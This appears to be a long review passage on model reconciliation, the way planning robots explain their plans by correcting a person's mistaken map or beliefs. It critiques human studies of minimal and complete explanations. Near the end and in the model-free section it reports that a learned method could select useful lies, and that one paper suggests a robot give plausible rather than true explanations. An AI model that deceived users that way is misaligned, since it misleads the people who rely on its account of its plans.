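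A conditional explanation lets the robot ask questions before it explains. It might ask whether the commander knows that a path has collapsed. If she does, the plan may already make sense to her. If she doesn't, the robot has asked a question and still has to explain. A standard search gives full weight to both outcomes and would avoid such a question, so the researchers reduced the weight of the worse outcome, to 0.4 in their tests, to make the algorithm more likely to ask.

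The algorithm for anytime explanations prioritizes speed. It guesses the person's beliefs where it is unsure of them, follows one line of search until it finds a set of corrections that works, and then asks the person whether its guesses were right. If they were wrong, it uses the answers to narrow the search and continues. It can also use spare time to look for a shorter explanation.

### Does asking shorten the exchange?

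The 2021 paper compares the three methods on 30 problems. In each, the simulated person lacked five facts and the system was unsure about three points. According to the paper, conditional search "produces shorter explanations whenever possible". That is fair if only facts are counted, since the conditional explanation contained fewer facts than the conformant one in 17 problems and the same number in the other 13.

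But a question also takes up the listener's time. Counting questions and facts together, the conditional exchange was longer than the conformant explanation in 19 problems, equal in seven and shorter in only four. Adding up the published figures for all 30 problems gives these totals:

| Method | Questions | Facts | Total | Average seconds to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformant | 0 | 112 | 112 | 253 |
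| Conditional | 49 | 89 | 138 | 387 |
| Anytime (first answer) | 60 | 81 | 141 | 20 |

Sreedharan and colleagues point out that the anytime exchanges were usually longer than the conformant explanations, but they don't mention that most of the conditional ones were too.

A question and a fact may not demand equal effort from the listener. On these totals, asking takes less effort overall if a question requires less than about half as much as a fact. That is plausible when someone at a screen can give a quick yes or no, but less so over a slow radio link, where the robot must wait for a reply to each question before it can continue.

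Conformant explanations may tell people some things they already know, because 51 of their 112 facts concerned points on which the system was unsure. The researchers suggest that this could annoy people and reduce their trust in the robot, but they did not test it.

### One message for two teammates

The same method can produce one explanation for several people. The planner treats beliefs that all of them share as certain and beliefs that only some of them hold as uncertain.

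In one example, a robot needs tools from a teammate inside a damaged building, while a commander watches from outside. Both people wrongly think that one path is clear and that another is closed. The teammate also wrongly thinks that a third path, near the robot's destination, is blocked. The robot plans to meet the teammate partway, which surprises both people. A single message with three facts corrects all these beliefs, but the commander needs only two of the facts, so the third doesn't help her.

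Two separate messages would contain five facts in total, although each person would read only what they needed. The single message is better on a shared radio channel, and it also avoids giving teammates different accounts of the same plan. But the method can include more than the team needs. If two people disagree on three points, the planner prepares for eight possible listeners even though there are only two.

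### Matching the listener's level of detail

Some listeners think about a task in less detail than the planner does. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2021), in *Using State Abstractions to Compute Personalized Contrastive Explanations for AI Agent Behavior*, treat such a listener's model as a copy of the planner's model with some kinds of fact left out. The possible models range from the full one to one that a complete novice might hold.

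The listener's question helps the system estimate how much she knows. Suppose a Mars rover returns to its base before sampling a rock. A novice might ask why it didn't go straight to the rock, and the rover could answer that sampling needs a battery charge above 75 per cent. An engineer might ask why it didn't recharge from its solar panels on the way. Her question suggests she already knows about the battery requirement, so the rover only has to tell her that the panels are not active.

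The planner considers only models in which the listener's foil would work, since she presumably thinks it would. It then looks for details that defeat the foil in the simplest of these models, because they will also defeat it in any more detailed model. When the simplified models merely leave facts out, the shortest explanation for the simplest models is also the shortest for the actual listener. Uncertainty about what she knows then doesn't make the explanation longer, whereas a conformant explanation often includes extra facts to cover that uncertainty. This result holds only if the listener has no false beliefs, since those would make her foil a poor guide to how much she knows.

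Finding the shortest explanation is still hard (NP-complete), because the planner has to choose the smallest set of details that rules out every foil. A greedy method gets close to the shortest explanation by repeatedly picking the detail that rules out the most remaining foils for its cost. For satellite-scheduling problems with four foils, it cut search time by about 68 per cent and raised explanation cost by only 1.4 per cent. In one rover problem, the shortest explanation required two changes to the listener's model, compared with 55 for explaining every missing detail.

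The researchers also tested simplification on 28 students, who played a version of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game. Players had to discover the rules and received an explanation whenever they tried an invalid move. The 14 who saw simplified explanations finished in 163.5 seconds on average and rated their workload at 8.4, against 200.9 seconds and 10.1 for the 14 who saw the full model. The groups were small. The simplified explanations also contained less text, so the study can't separate the benefit of a simpler model from that of having less to read.

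### Learning what needs saying

A system can also learn from people's reactions instead of using a mental model. In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Hernandez, Mishra and colleagues (2019) showed people a simulated warehouse robot that took a detour to an inspection station because it was carrying a fragile box. Participants watched eight runs and marked the moves they found inexplicable. Before every run except the first, they received one of seven messages about the robot. The researchers then trained a simple model to predict, from the messages people had received, which moves they would still find inexplicable.

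The study recruited 45 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded seven who had found nothing surprising in the first run. The trained model scored 0.935 in cross-validation, which tests it on answers held back from training. However, a model that never predicted surprise would have been right about 93 per cent of the time on one test set, because only about 7 per cent of its labels marked a move as inexplicable. The paper also reports precision and recall of about 0.96 on a test set of this kind. These figures would be stronger evidence if they refer to the surprising moves, but the paper does not specify whether they do.

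By the formal definition, a minimal explanation had to state both that the box was fragile and that fragile boxes need inspection. The trained model predicted that the second statement would be enough, because people would infer that this box must be fragile. If so, a minimal explanation can be longer than necessary, because its definition ignores what listeners can infer. The researchers did not test the single message on new participants.

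The method assumes that new users resemble those who supplied the training data. It also doesn't require messages to be true, and the researchers acknowledge that it could learn to select useful lies.

### Newer ways to search

Logic-based solvers make better use of failed attempts. Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2020), in *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, translate the system's and the person's models into logical statements. They then look for the smallest set of the system's statements that, combined with the person's model, proves the plan is optimal. When a candidate set fails, the solver finds a group of statements, at least one of which must be in any successful explanation. The next candidate is the smallest set that includes at least one statement from every group found so far.

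In the dispatcher's case, the solver would start with no facts and find that the closed bridge is essential. It would then try that fact alone and find that the height limit is essential too. The third candidate, with both facts, succeeds. The solver never has to try the height limit alone, which saves one test here, and the saving grows with the number of differences. Vasileiou and colleagues found that their solver clearly outperformed the 2017 planning-based search when explanations were long or the models differed a lot, which are cases that search handles poorly.

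Even so, Sreedharan and Bercher (2026) say in *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems* that most methods work through the possibilities blindly. They propose translating the whole task into planning problems that existing software can solve. In one version, a "leader" chooses the explanation and a "follower" checks whether it is valid. The other uses actions that can have more than one outcome.

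Other researchers have focused on cases where the person's mental model is unknown. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) proposes finding the explanation through dialogue, since people may change their minds without the robot knowing. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) needs no explicit mental model, and can also explain differences that don't affect whether the plan is optimal, such as conflicting beliefs about the starting state. It therefore applies more widely, but gives up the test used for MCEs to determine when enough has been said. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) includes model reconciliation in a broader design for understandable agents and leaves numerical experiments to future work.

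### Systems for which nobody can compute the best plan

All the exact searches for an MCE or MME rely on finding the cost of the best plan. Many physical machines are hybrid systems, which combine separate steps with continuous change, as when a warehouse robot moves from one area to another while its battery drains. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, notes that optimal planning for such systems is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Even the question of whether a plan exists is undecidable in general, although decidable for some restricted types of system. An MCE search could therefore get stuck testing its first candidate.

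Sarwar also questions whether explanations need optimal plans, and applies model reconciliation to explaining why no plan exists. In one example, a person expects a warehouse robot to follow a certain route. The algorithm checks that route against the robot's map, finds an obstacle in one cell and reports it. If a route is clear on the map, the algorithm checks whether the robot's physical limits allow it, for instance whether the battery would last. If they don't, it looks for an irreducible infeasible set, which is a group of constraints that cannot all hold together but could if any one were dropped.

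Such an explanation contains nothing unnecessary, and the algorithm can find it without knowing the cost of the best plan. But it covers only the route being examined, so a person considering several routes may need several explanations.

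## What people say when they explain a plan themselves

An algorithm can find the smallest set of facts that justifies a plan, but a person explaining the same plan might choose different facts. In February 2018, Chakraborti and colleagues posted what they believed was the first test of these explanations on people, and they published it in 2019. In the first of its two studies, students played a robot and explained its routes to a teammate whose map was out of date. Students who weren't told to be brief mostly marked every difference between the two maps. Those who had to use as little information as they could mostly marked the smallest set of differences that would justify the route.

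Chakraborti and colleagues concluded that people prefer minimal explanations when communication is constrained. The results are consistent with this, but the second group's instructions were very close to the definition of an MCE, so the results may only show that people can follow those instructions.

### The search-and-rescue task

A robot is inside a damaged building, and a human teammate directs the operation from outside. Both started with the same blueprint. Since then, falling rubble has closed some passages and collapsed walls have opened others, and only the robot has seen the changes. It can clear some of the rubble with extra effort, but not all of it. The teammate has other work to do, so the robot plans its own routes and does not report every change.

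This setting suits the theory because the robot can reasonably base its estimate of the teammate's beliefs on the blueprint they shared. Chakraborti and colleagues also chose it because they thought a logistics problem would need experts, while people without training can read a map.

The choice limits what the study can show. The robot and its teammate disagree only about which passages are clear, so every difference between their models is in the starting state. In principle they could also disagree about the goal or about what the robot can do. The algorithms treat all these differences alike, but the distinction could matter to people, who can point to a blocked corridor on a map but would have to find words for a rule such as "moving requires a tucked arm".

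### An example with three corridors

Suppose three corridors lead to the room the robot has to inspect. Corridor A costs 7, corridor B costs 6, and corridor D, on the far side of the building, costs 15. Only A is actually clear, so the robot plans to use it. The teammate's map wrongly shows A as blocked and the other two as clear, so she expects the robot to take B.

The table gives her view of the robot's route after each possible set of corrections.

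| Corridors corrected | Best route on her map | Robot's route through A |
|---|---|---|
| None | B, at 6 | Blocked |
| A | B, at 6 | Clear, but B looks better |
| B | D, at 15 | Blocked |
| D | B, at 6 | Blocked |
| A and B | A, at 7 | Best |
| A and D | B, at 6 | Clear, but B looks better |
| B and D | None | Blocked |
| A, B and D | A, at 7 | Best |

The PPE is {A}, because A is the only corridor on the robot's route. It shows her that the route works, but she would still prefer B. The MCE is {A, B}, which shows her that the robot's route is open and the one she expected is closed. The MPE is {A, B, D}, but correcting D doesn't strengthen the case for A, because the route through D costs 15 and the route through A costs 7.

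The strict formula would give an empty PPE, as it did for the courier's dispatcher, because a blocked corridor is part of the starting state. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore used a variant for their maps. It shows that the robot can carry out its plan and contrasts this with one particular plan that the teammate expected.

In this example {A, B} is also the MME, because learning about D later would not change her mind. A participant who marked A and B might have been trying to say as little as possible, or to say enough that nothing learned later would change the conclusion, and the drawing would be the same either way. The study left out MMEs on the grounds that they matter mainly when a robot explains several plans over a long period.

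A real map can need more corrections to do the same two jobs. In *Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati describe a robot that has to take a photograph in a building of this kind. Its best route uses two passages that the commander believes are closed, and the route she expects uses one that is no longer clear. The explanation corrects her about all three passages, which shows her that the robot's route is open and the one she expected is blocked.

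### What the participants had to do

Chakraborti and colleagues recruited students through an email from a department secretary, so that nobody would know about the research beforehand. The students were aged 18 to 29 and received $10 each. The researchers discarded the data of five who had misunderstood the instructions. That left 22 students, with 12 in the first condition and 10 in the second.

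Each problem showed two maps side by side. The left map was the true one, with the plan, the starting position and the goal. The right map was the teammate's. Participants had to convince the teammate that the plan was correct and optimal by annotating the right map. They first saw how to annotate a sample map, but not how to explain a plan with it. Each participant then had 12 plans to explain, for a total of 144 explanations in the first condition and 120 in the second if everyone finished.

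In the first condition, participants had to make sure their plan was correct and optimal on the teammate's updated map. In the second, they had to do the same with as little information as they felt was needed.

The researchers had five hypotheses, and judged the results as follows.

| Hypothesis | Their verdict |
|---|---|
| People use model differences as a key ingredient of explanations | Supported |
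| People prefer complete explanations (MCEs and MPEs) to PPEs when the teammate could have several routes in mind | Supported |
| People leave out details that are irrelevant to the plan | Not supported |
| People's explanations are closer to MCEs than to MPEs | Not supported |
| The preference for MCEs is stronger when communication is restricted | Supported |

### What they marked

The researchers sorted the explanations into MCEs, PPEs, MPEs and "other". According to the later account by Sreedharan and colleagues, they did this by comparing each one with what the algorithm might have produced.

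Participants clearly preferred MPEs in the first condition, while most produced MCEs in the second. PPEs and "other" explanations were rare. The counts appear only in bar charts, so it is hard to say how large the shift between the conditions was.

The preference for MPEs surprised the researchers, who had expected at least a mild tendency towards MCEs even without instruction. They suggest that people chose MPEs because the full lists of differences were not very long and participants had no time limit. The photograph paper supports the first reason, as the average MCE had only 2.5 facts in an experiment that used the same maps.

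The full list may also have been easier for the participants to produce. To draw an MPE, they only had to compare two maps and copy the differences. To draw an MCE, they had to imagine which route the teammate would choose after each correction. In the corridor example, they could safely leave out D only after checking that D can't beat A. Marking D is quick and can't spoil the explanation, because an MPE is always complete. So participants in the first condition may have wanted the teammate to know everything, or they may have wanted to avoid the extra thinking. The questions at the end of the study did not cover their reasons for marking what they did.

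It is also unclear whether the shortage of PPEs is a sign that people naturally produce contrastive explanations, as Chakraborti and colleagues believe. Such explanations rule out the alternatives as well as showing that the plan works. Participants in both conditions were told to show that the plan was optimal, and marking only corridor A would not have done that. The study can't show whether people asked only to "explain the route" would also have marked corridor B.

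The categories may also have overlapped. The 2019 paper gives the number of maps on which a PPE could not prove that the plan was optimal as four in one place and five in another. On the other seven or eight of the 12 maps, a PPE was complete, so if it was also as short as possible, it was an MCE too. The paper doesn't explain which label such an explanation received. If the researchers called it an MCE, the results would include few PPEs whatever the participants had in mind.

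### Did the participants think the marks were enough?

After the 12 plans, participants rated three statements on a five-point scale: that map updates were necessary to explain their plans, that map updates were sufficient, and that the plans were easy to explain.

In the first condition, most people agreed that the updates were necessary but were less sure that the updates were sufficient. Many had added comments in words to their worksheets. In the second condition, more people were again convinced that the updates were necessary than that they were sufficient, and confidence was lower than in the first. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that the instruction to use minimal information may have caused the drop.

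According to their more positive summary table, most participants thought that correcting model differences was both necessary and sufficient for explaining a plan. The 2021 journal version repeats both this claim and the passage about participants' doubts. The passage is more reliable because it describes the ratings themselves and matches what people did on their worksheets.

The doubts about sufficiency are more interesting than the agreement about necessity, because participants had just spent the session updating maps as instructed and were likely to call the updates necessary. The researchers acknowledge that they primed people to annotate. Their theory assumes that explanations convey model differences, and they wanted to find out which differences people would convey. That aim is reasonable, but the priming leaves the first hypothesis almost untested. A stronger test would have given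 participants a blank page instead of a map to update.

Most of the explanations in the first condition were MPEs. After an MPE, the teammate's map is identical to the participant's, so if people still felt that something was missing, it can't have been a model difference. They may have doubted that the teammate would see from the corrected map that the route was the best one. The theory assumes that she will, but people who have just worked through 12 of these maps may be less inclined to assume it.

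### Three kinds of explanation that nobody had planned for

Chakraborti and colleagues describe three kinds of explanation that fell outside their categories. They do not report how common each one was.

Some explanations left out what the teammate would see for herself. If she watches the robot drive through corridor A, she can work out that A must be clear, so the robot only has to tell her that B is blocked. This works after the drive, or during it if she has a video feed. Before the robot sets off, the same explanation would work poorly, because she would still think A is blocked too and would expect the robot to take D.

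But she might not need to see the robot move. If she trusts it not to plan a route through solid rubble, she can infer from the plan alone that A is clear. An MCE doesn't account for this kind of inference, as in the example of the warehouse robot's fragile box.

Other participants named a foil. Doing so can shorten an explanation, but these participants tended to add the comparison to their map updates, which made their explanations longer.

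The third kind compared costs. A participant might point out that the route through A costs 7 and the only other route costs 15. Participants also gave these comparisons in addition to the map updates. In the corridor example, the teammate would learn nothing new from them, because her map already shows the corridor lengths, but she would not have to add up the routes herself. Planning researchers had studied such explanations long before model reconciliation, and Chakraborti and colleagues accept that they are still relevant alongside it.

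Only the first of the three reliably shortens the message. The other two help with reasoning, which fits the participants' doubts about whether map updates were enough. They also make the sorting harder to interpret, because the paper reports that "many" participants added free text but puts very few explanations in the "other" category. A map with every difference marked and a cost comparison written underneath could count as an MPE or as something else. The researchers seem to have sorted mostly by the marks.

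### An instruction to be brief is not a limit

The fifth hypothesis was about restrictions on communication, but the experiment did not restrict participants' communication. Participants in the second condition were given an instruction and decided for themselves what satisfied it. They could make as many marks as they liked, with no deadline and no penalty for each mark. The summary table nevertheless includes the claim that participants produced MCEs when "their communication capability was explicitly restricted".

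Real limits on communication could produce quite different explanations. Suppose the robot in the corridor example can send only one correction, which is not enough for a complete explanation. It could tell the teammate that A is clear, which shows that its plan works but leaves her thinking that B is better. Or it could tell her that B is blocked, which rules out her plan but gives her no reason to think the robot's will work. The study offers no evidence about which correction people would choose, because none of the participants had to choose.

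A shortage of time might even lead people to include more differences, because copying every difference takes much less thought than finding the smallest sufficient set. An explainer with thirty seconds and a map with four differences might well mark all four. A brief explanation helps a listener who is short of time, but the explainer needs time to work out what to leave out. The experiments described in a later section enforce such limits, so they are better evidence on this point than the second condition.

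Participants in the second condition were also told to make the plan optimal on the teammate's map with minimal information, which is the definition of an MCE in everyday language. Most of them produced MCEs, but because the instruction had described one, this does not tell us much about what people prefer.

Most participants found an MCE by eye, without the computer's long search, at least on maps where the answer was usually two or three facts. Their explanations were also brief but complete. Someone who only wanted to make fewer marks could have stopped at corridor A and left the explanation incomplete.

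### How much weight can 22 people bear?

Chakraborti and colleagues report no significance tests for this study. The 264 explanations came from 22 people, and a person who explains 12 maps in a row is likely to settle into a habit, so a clear difference in the bar charts may be weaker evidence than it looks. If nine of the 12 people in the first condition had decided at the start to copy every difference, those nine decisions would appear in the chart as 108 MPEs. An analysis that took account of this would compare people rather than explanations, and there were only 12 people in one condition and 10 in the other.

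The researchers don't report whether they assigned people to the conditions at random, or which condition the five excluded participants were in. Those five were almost a fifth of the 27 people who took part, and if that many misunderstood the task, others may have only half understood it. All the participants were students, and they had no building to search and no teammate waiting for an answer.

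The study measured what students produced, and the researchers say explicitly that it did not measure whether the explanations worked. In their second study, other participants judged plans with the help of explanations that algorithms had generated. They did not see the students' marks or the comments that the students had felt the need to add.

It is believable that people mark fewer differences when asked to, and that they are more inclined to mark all of them when the list is short. A larger sample is unlikely to reverse either result. The claim that people under a real communication limit would choose MCEs goes well beyond the evidence.

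### Choosing a route that needs less explaining

Participants had to justify the route given on the worksheet. A robot with limited bandwidth could instead choose a route that takes fewer words to justify.

The robot with the camera had such a route. Its best plan needed three facts. It could also clear some rubble and follow a different path, which was more work, but then it only had to explain that one passage was blocked. The planner that Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati designed for this situation chooses the plan and the explanation together. It looks for the pair with the lowest value of

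|E| + α × (C(π) − C\*)

Here |E| is the number of facts in the explanation, C(π) is the cost of the plan in the robot's own model, and C\* is the lowest possible cost in that model. The plan must also be optimal in the listener's corrected model. The constant α sets how many facts, at most, the robot will explain to save one unit of cost.

Suppose the robot could clear the rubble in corridor B, which would raise the cost of that route from 6 to 10. If it tells the teammate that B is blocked, clearing B becomes the best plan on her map, ahead of D at 15. This plan requires telling her one fact and has a cost 3 higher than the route through A, so its value is 1 + 3α. The route through A requires telling her two facts and has no extra cost, so its value is 2. The robot should clear the rubble if α is less than one third, and take A if it is more.

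Choosing a plan that needs less explanation can raise the plan's cost considerably. On the experiment's maps, the robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and took 2.5 facts to explain. Compromise plans took one fact and had a cost of 8.5. Plans that needed no explanation had a cost of 16, almost three times that of the best plans. These averages come from different sets of cases, so the comparison is only approximate. Even so, tripling a plan's cost to avoid stating two or three facts would make sense only if the robot had a very poor radio link or a very impatient teammate.

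The designer has to set α, and the study of human explainers doesn't help with this because its participants could not change the plan. A person in the robot's position might well choose a longer route if it was easier to explain.

### Later experiments on explaining routes

No direct replication of the map study seems to have appeared by late 2026. Two later experiments asked people to explain routes without limiting what they could say, and the results were rather different.

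Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Explanation as Rational Communication*, recruited 100 people for a task in which Alice walks her friend Bob through a small town to buy a snack at one of two shops. Up to four unusual circumstances may affect her route: the main street is closed for a parade, she needs cash, one of the shops is shut, or the bank workers are on strike. Bob asks why they are going this way. Participants chose Alice's answer by ticking any or none of four statements, one about each circumstance. Each participant saw nine of 15 scenarios.

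People were selective without being told to be. When Alice turned east because she needed cash, most people ticked only that reason. In other scenarios they ticked two statements. When Bob's question made little sense, because nothing about the route should have surprised him, most people ticked nothing. They almost never told Bob things he already knew.

Participants sometimes told Bob more than his question required. In one scenario, Alice was walking to a cash machine because the bank was closed. Participants told Bob about the bank, but they also mentioned that the main street was closed, which would matter only on the way back. In that respect, their explanations were closer to an MCE, which has to justify the whole plan, than to the shortest answer to his question.

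Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model of these choices. In the model, Alice picks a message u with a probability proportional to

exp(β × (V(u) − c(u)))

V(u) measures how well Bob will understand the current step and later ones after hearing the message, with less weight on steps further in the future. The cost c(u) combines the length of the message with a "social cost" for each statement Bob already knows, because people can find it condescending to be told what they already know. The constant β controls how consistently Alice picks the best message.

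The full model fitted people's answers well, with an r² of 0.88 (a value of 1 would be a perfect fit). The r² fell to 0.51 without the social cost, and to 0.81 without Alice's concern for Bob's future confusion. Chandra and colleagues fitted each version to the same answers they used to score it, so the figures are better for comparing the versions than for predicting how the model would do on new scenarios. The comparison still suggests that length alone poorly explains why people leave things out.

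People in the map study behaved differently, marking everything when they weren't told to be brief. Ticking four boxes takes no more work than marking four corridors, so effort alone can't explain the difference. One likely reason is that the unnecessary facts were of different kinds. In the town, people avoided telling Bob things he already knew. In an MPE, every mark is news to the teammate, even if it has no bearing on the plan. The social awkwardness of repeating what someone knows wouldn't discourage anyone from marking corridor D, because the teammate is wrong about it and might be glad to know. The tasks also had different goals. Bob had asked about one turn in the route, whereas the students had to prove that a whole plan was optimal, which made it safer to include too much.

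In the second experiment in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (Zhou, Besch and colleagues, 2026), 50 people saw complete maps of 24 mazes, each with a hidden treasure. For each maze, they could write whatever they liked in a message to help a partner who could see only the area close by. The 1,200 messages averaged 21 words.

The distance to the treasure had almost no effect on the length of the messages (a correlation of 0.08). People wrote more when the maze had many narrow corridors and dead ends (0.73), and less when it was open (−0.74). Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because a wrong turn is harder for the partner to recover from in a narrow maze than in an open one. In an open maze, a message as short as "top-left corner" may be enough.

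The people who wrote these messages seem to have used their words where a mistake would do the most harm. An algorithm that finds an MCE can't do this, because it counts every correction equally. Another 50 people rated a selection of the messages for helpfulness. Their ratings followed a computer estimate of how well a listener would do with each message, and once the researchers controlled for that estimate, the number of words made hardly any difference. Messages that gave only the treasure's location scored 25 on average, while those that also explained how to get there scored 64.

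The partner in the maze, however, needed directions rather than a justification. Someone about to follow a route needs to know that it works and where to turn, but not that it beats every alternative. If the teammate in the corridor example were going to walk to the room herself, "take corridor A, it's clear" would get her there by the best route. That message is a PPE, which hardly anyone produced when the task was to prove that the robot had chosen well.

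## How people judge plans after receiving an explanation

In their second study, Chakraborti and colleagues examined how people judged a robot's plans after receiving explanations. The 27 participants played the commander outside the damaged building. They judged whether each of 12 plans was the best available or merely workable, and could give up a few points to see an explanation first.

Most people who asked for an explanation reached the conclusion that the theory predicts. This supports the theory less than it seems to, because anyone who called every plan optimal after an explanation would have reached the predicted conclusion nearly as often. The study is more informative about when people ask. They often skipped explanations that they needed according to the theory, and sometimes asked about plans that already looked optimal.

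### The game

Each participant saw a map with a starting point and a goal, and knew that the robot's map might differ. The robot's route then appeared on the participant's map. The participant could call the plan optimal, call it workable but not optimal, ask for an explanation, or pass. An explanation was a set of changes to the participant's map.

The 12 maps were the ones the students had annotated in the first study. On six of them, everyone saw the robot's optimal plan, and those who asked for an explanation received an MPE, an MCE or a PPE at random. On the other six, some participants instead saw either an explicable plan, which came with an empty explanation, or a compromise (a "balanced" plan), which came with a short one.

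| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Judging the plan correctly | +50 |
| Judging it incorrectly | −20 |
| Asking for an explanation | −5 |
| Passing | 0 |
| Accepting a plan that the robot could not carry out | −400 |

None of the plans was impossible. The researchers announced the 400-point penalty to stop people from guessing about plans they did not understand. Participants received $10, plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their score.

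Participants lost five points for each explanation they asked for, whatever its length, so their only reason to prefer two facts to five was to save reading effort. The study therefore can't show whether people short of time or bandwidth would judge plans better with an MCE than with an MPE.

### When an explanation is worth five points

Suppose a participant has a probability p of judging a plan correctly without help, and q after an explanation. Leaving aside passing and the 400-point threat, her expected scores are:

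Without asking: 50p − 20(1 − p) = 70p − 20

After asking: 70q − 25

Asking pays when

q − p > 5/70 ≈ 0.07

An explanation is worth asking for if it raises a person's chance of being right by more than about seven percentage points. Someone who is 60 per cent sure should ask if she expects to be at least 68 per cent sure afterwards. If she is 95 per cent sure, she should not ask, because even certainty would add only five points.

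The threat makes asking for an explanation much more attractive. If she accepts an impossible plan, she loses 400 points, but if an explanation exposes the problem, she can pass and lose only five. That alone makes asking worthwhile if she thinks the plan has more than a 1 in 80 chance of being impossible.

The bonus scheme also encouraged participants to buy explanations. The top bonus of $10 required 540 points, which is exactly what a participant would score by buying an explanation for all 12 maps and judging every plan correctly. One mistake would rule out the top bonus even for a participant who bought no explanations, since she would score 530 and receive $7.

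### How accurate were the answers?

Chakraborti and colleagues report that people who asked for an explanation were "overwhelmingly" able to choose correctly. This was true for MPEs and MCEs, after which the right answer was that the plan was optimal, and for PPEs, including those that could not prove the plan optimal. The percentages of right, wrong and passed answers appear only in a bar chart. The text does not give the exact accuracy for each type of explanation or report a test of the differences between them.

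The PPEs in this experiment dealt with only one rival route, so they fell short when another still looked better. Suppose that corridor D in the three-corridor building from the previous section has a cost of 6.5 instead of 15. A PPE corrects the commander about A and about B, the route she expected. Her map still wrongly shows D as clear, so D looks slightly better to her than A, which has a cost of 7. In a case like this, the researchers counted "workable but not optimal" as the right answer about the robot's plan.

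That is correct on her map but false in the real building, where D is blocked and the robot has chosen the best available route. The analysis measures whether people draw the conclusion that their corrected map supports, which is a sensible test of whether they understood the explanation. But an incomplete PPE that leads a commander to reject a good plan is still a failure for her purposes, even if her answer counts as "correct".

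Only these PPEs could show whether participants read an explanation carefully or simply trusted it. After any other explanation of the robot's optimal plan, the right answer was "optimal". If the three types came up equally often and the maps contributed equally, a participant who always answered "optimal" after an explanation would have been right 86 to 89 per cent of the time. High overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence that people worked through the corrections.

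The researchers state that people judged the incomplete PPEs correctly too, which is evidence against blind trust, but they can't have had many answers about incomplete PPEs. With 27 participants and three types of explanation, about nine people per map would have been shown a PPE if they asked for an explanation. If 60 per cent of them asked, five or six would have seen one, giving about 27 answers at most across five maps.

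The paper also counts these maps inconsistently, with four in the description of the experiment and five in the results. Whether "workable but not optimal" is the right answer on the disputed map depends on which count is used, and this could reclassify about a fifth of the answers that matter most.

### Only those who asked

The accuracy figures cover only participants who requested an explanation. The researchers later defended this choice by saying that people who don't ask may be reasoning from a different map than the one on the screen, in which case the theory makes no prediction about them. That is a fair reason to exclude them from a test of the algorithms.

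Participants chose whether to ask for an explanation before they knew which type they would get, so this choice does not bias the comparison between types. But it prevents any estimate of how much the explanations helped. People who asked may have been more careful, or better at reading maps, and might have judged many of the plans correctly anyway. If they were right 90 per cent of the time and would have been right 85 per cent of the time without help, the explanations improved their judgement by five percentage points, less than the seven needed to justify the price.

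Many participants judged the same plans without asking for an explanation, which would have allowed a rough comparison, but the paper does not report how often these participants were right. A better design would have withheld the explanation from a random half of those who asked for one and compared the two halves.

Participants also answered five questions at the end. Most agreed that the explanations were helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown during the study. This growth is hard to attribute to the explanations, because the researchers had warned participants about impossible plans and then showed them only possible ones. Trust might have grown somewhat even if the robot had explained nothing.

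### Too few questions and too many

Participants asked much more often about plans that looked suboptimal on their map than about explicable ones, as the researchers had predicted. But as mentioned earlier, they also skipped about 40 per cent of the explanations they should have needed and asked about roughly a third of the plans that already looked optimal.

These rates are uncertain. A companion paper by Chakraborti and colleagues, which uses the same experiment to study compromise plans, gives the rate of missing requests as 20 to 25 per cent. That figure comes from two maps and 54 responses. Only 13 of the responses concerned explicable plans, so "almost a third" of those 13 is about four requests. The same paper reports 382 responses in total, but 27 people judging 12 maps each would give 324.

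Chakraborti and colleagues attribute the unnecessary requests to the caution that the game encouraged and the difficulty of working out the best route. Both explanations are plausible, but participants could have made these requests without being unusually cautious. A participant who cared only about her average score should have asked about a plan that looked optimal if she thought there was more than a 1 in 80 chance that it was impossible. She knew that her map might be wrong, so this fear was reasonable.

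The missing requests are a bigger problem for the theory, because both the threat and the bonus gave people reasons to ask. The researchers mainly attribute them to limits on people's reasoning. That would fit someone who doesn't notice a shorter route on her map and so sees nothing that needs explaining.

Participants may have had other reasons not to request an explanation. The game asked whether the plan was optimal or merely workable, so a participant who noticed a shorter route could answer "workable" without one. In ordinary life, a surprising plan from a competent robot calls for an explanation, but the game's question already allowed for a poor plan. Other participants may have trusted the robot to have chosen well and answered "optimal" without paying for an explanation. The researchers checked whether requests fell as trust grew and found no clear trend. This is evidence against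 growing trust, but some participants may have trusted the robot from the start.

Surprise seems to be one reason people ask for explanations, even when they give up nothing by asking. In a survey described in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), people considered scenarios involving a household robot, rated their surprise on a five-point scale and said whether they wanted an explanation. They wanted explanations more often when they were more surprised (p < 0.001). The pseudo R² was 0.21, where 0 means surprise doesn't help predict who will ask and 1 means it predicts this perfectly. A robot that volunteers explanations only when it expects surprise would therefore still misjudge many people.

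### Two kinds of participant

Averages may not show how individuals behaved. When Chakraborti and colleagues counted how often each person asked about plans that looked suboptimal, the distribution had two peaks, one for people who asked most of the time and one for people who seldom did. The researchers had expected a single peak and interpreted the result as a split between people who avoid risk and people who accept it.

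A split like this would change how to interpret the 40 per cent of cases with no request. An average request rate of about 60 per cent could come from 27 people who each ask about three times in five, or from 16 who always ask and 11 who never do. If each person asks only some of the time, the reason may be that some maps are harder to read than others. If people either always or never ask, limits on reasoning are a less convincing explanation for the missing requests, and the accuracy results would come largely from those who always ask.

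With 27 people and at most 12 plans each, two peaks could also appear by chance, and the researchers report no test for this. Still, the pattern gives reason to doubt that one explanation policy would suit everyone. People who seldom ask would hear far more than they want from a robot that explains every surprising route, but some of them would misunderstand its plan if it waited for requests.

### Changing the plan to save words

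A robot can also reduce the need for explanations by behaving as people expect. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) recommends that a service robot sometimes do this to improve the user's experience. It also suggests that such a robot may do better to give a plausible explanation that the user will accept than a true one. Model reconciliation does not allow untrue explanations, and a robot that changes its route to match people's expectations has less need for them because it has less to explain.

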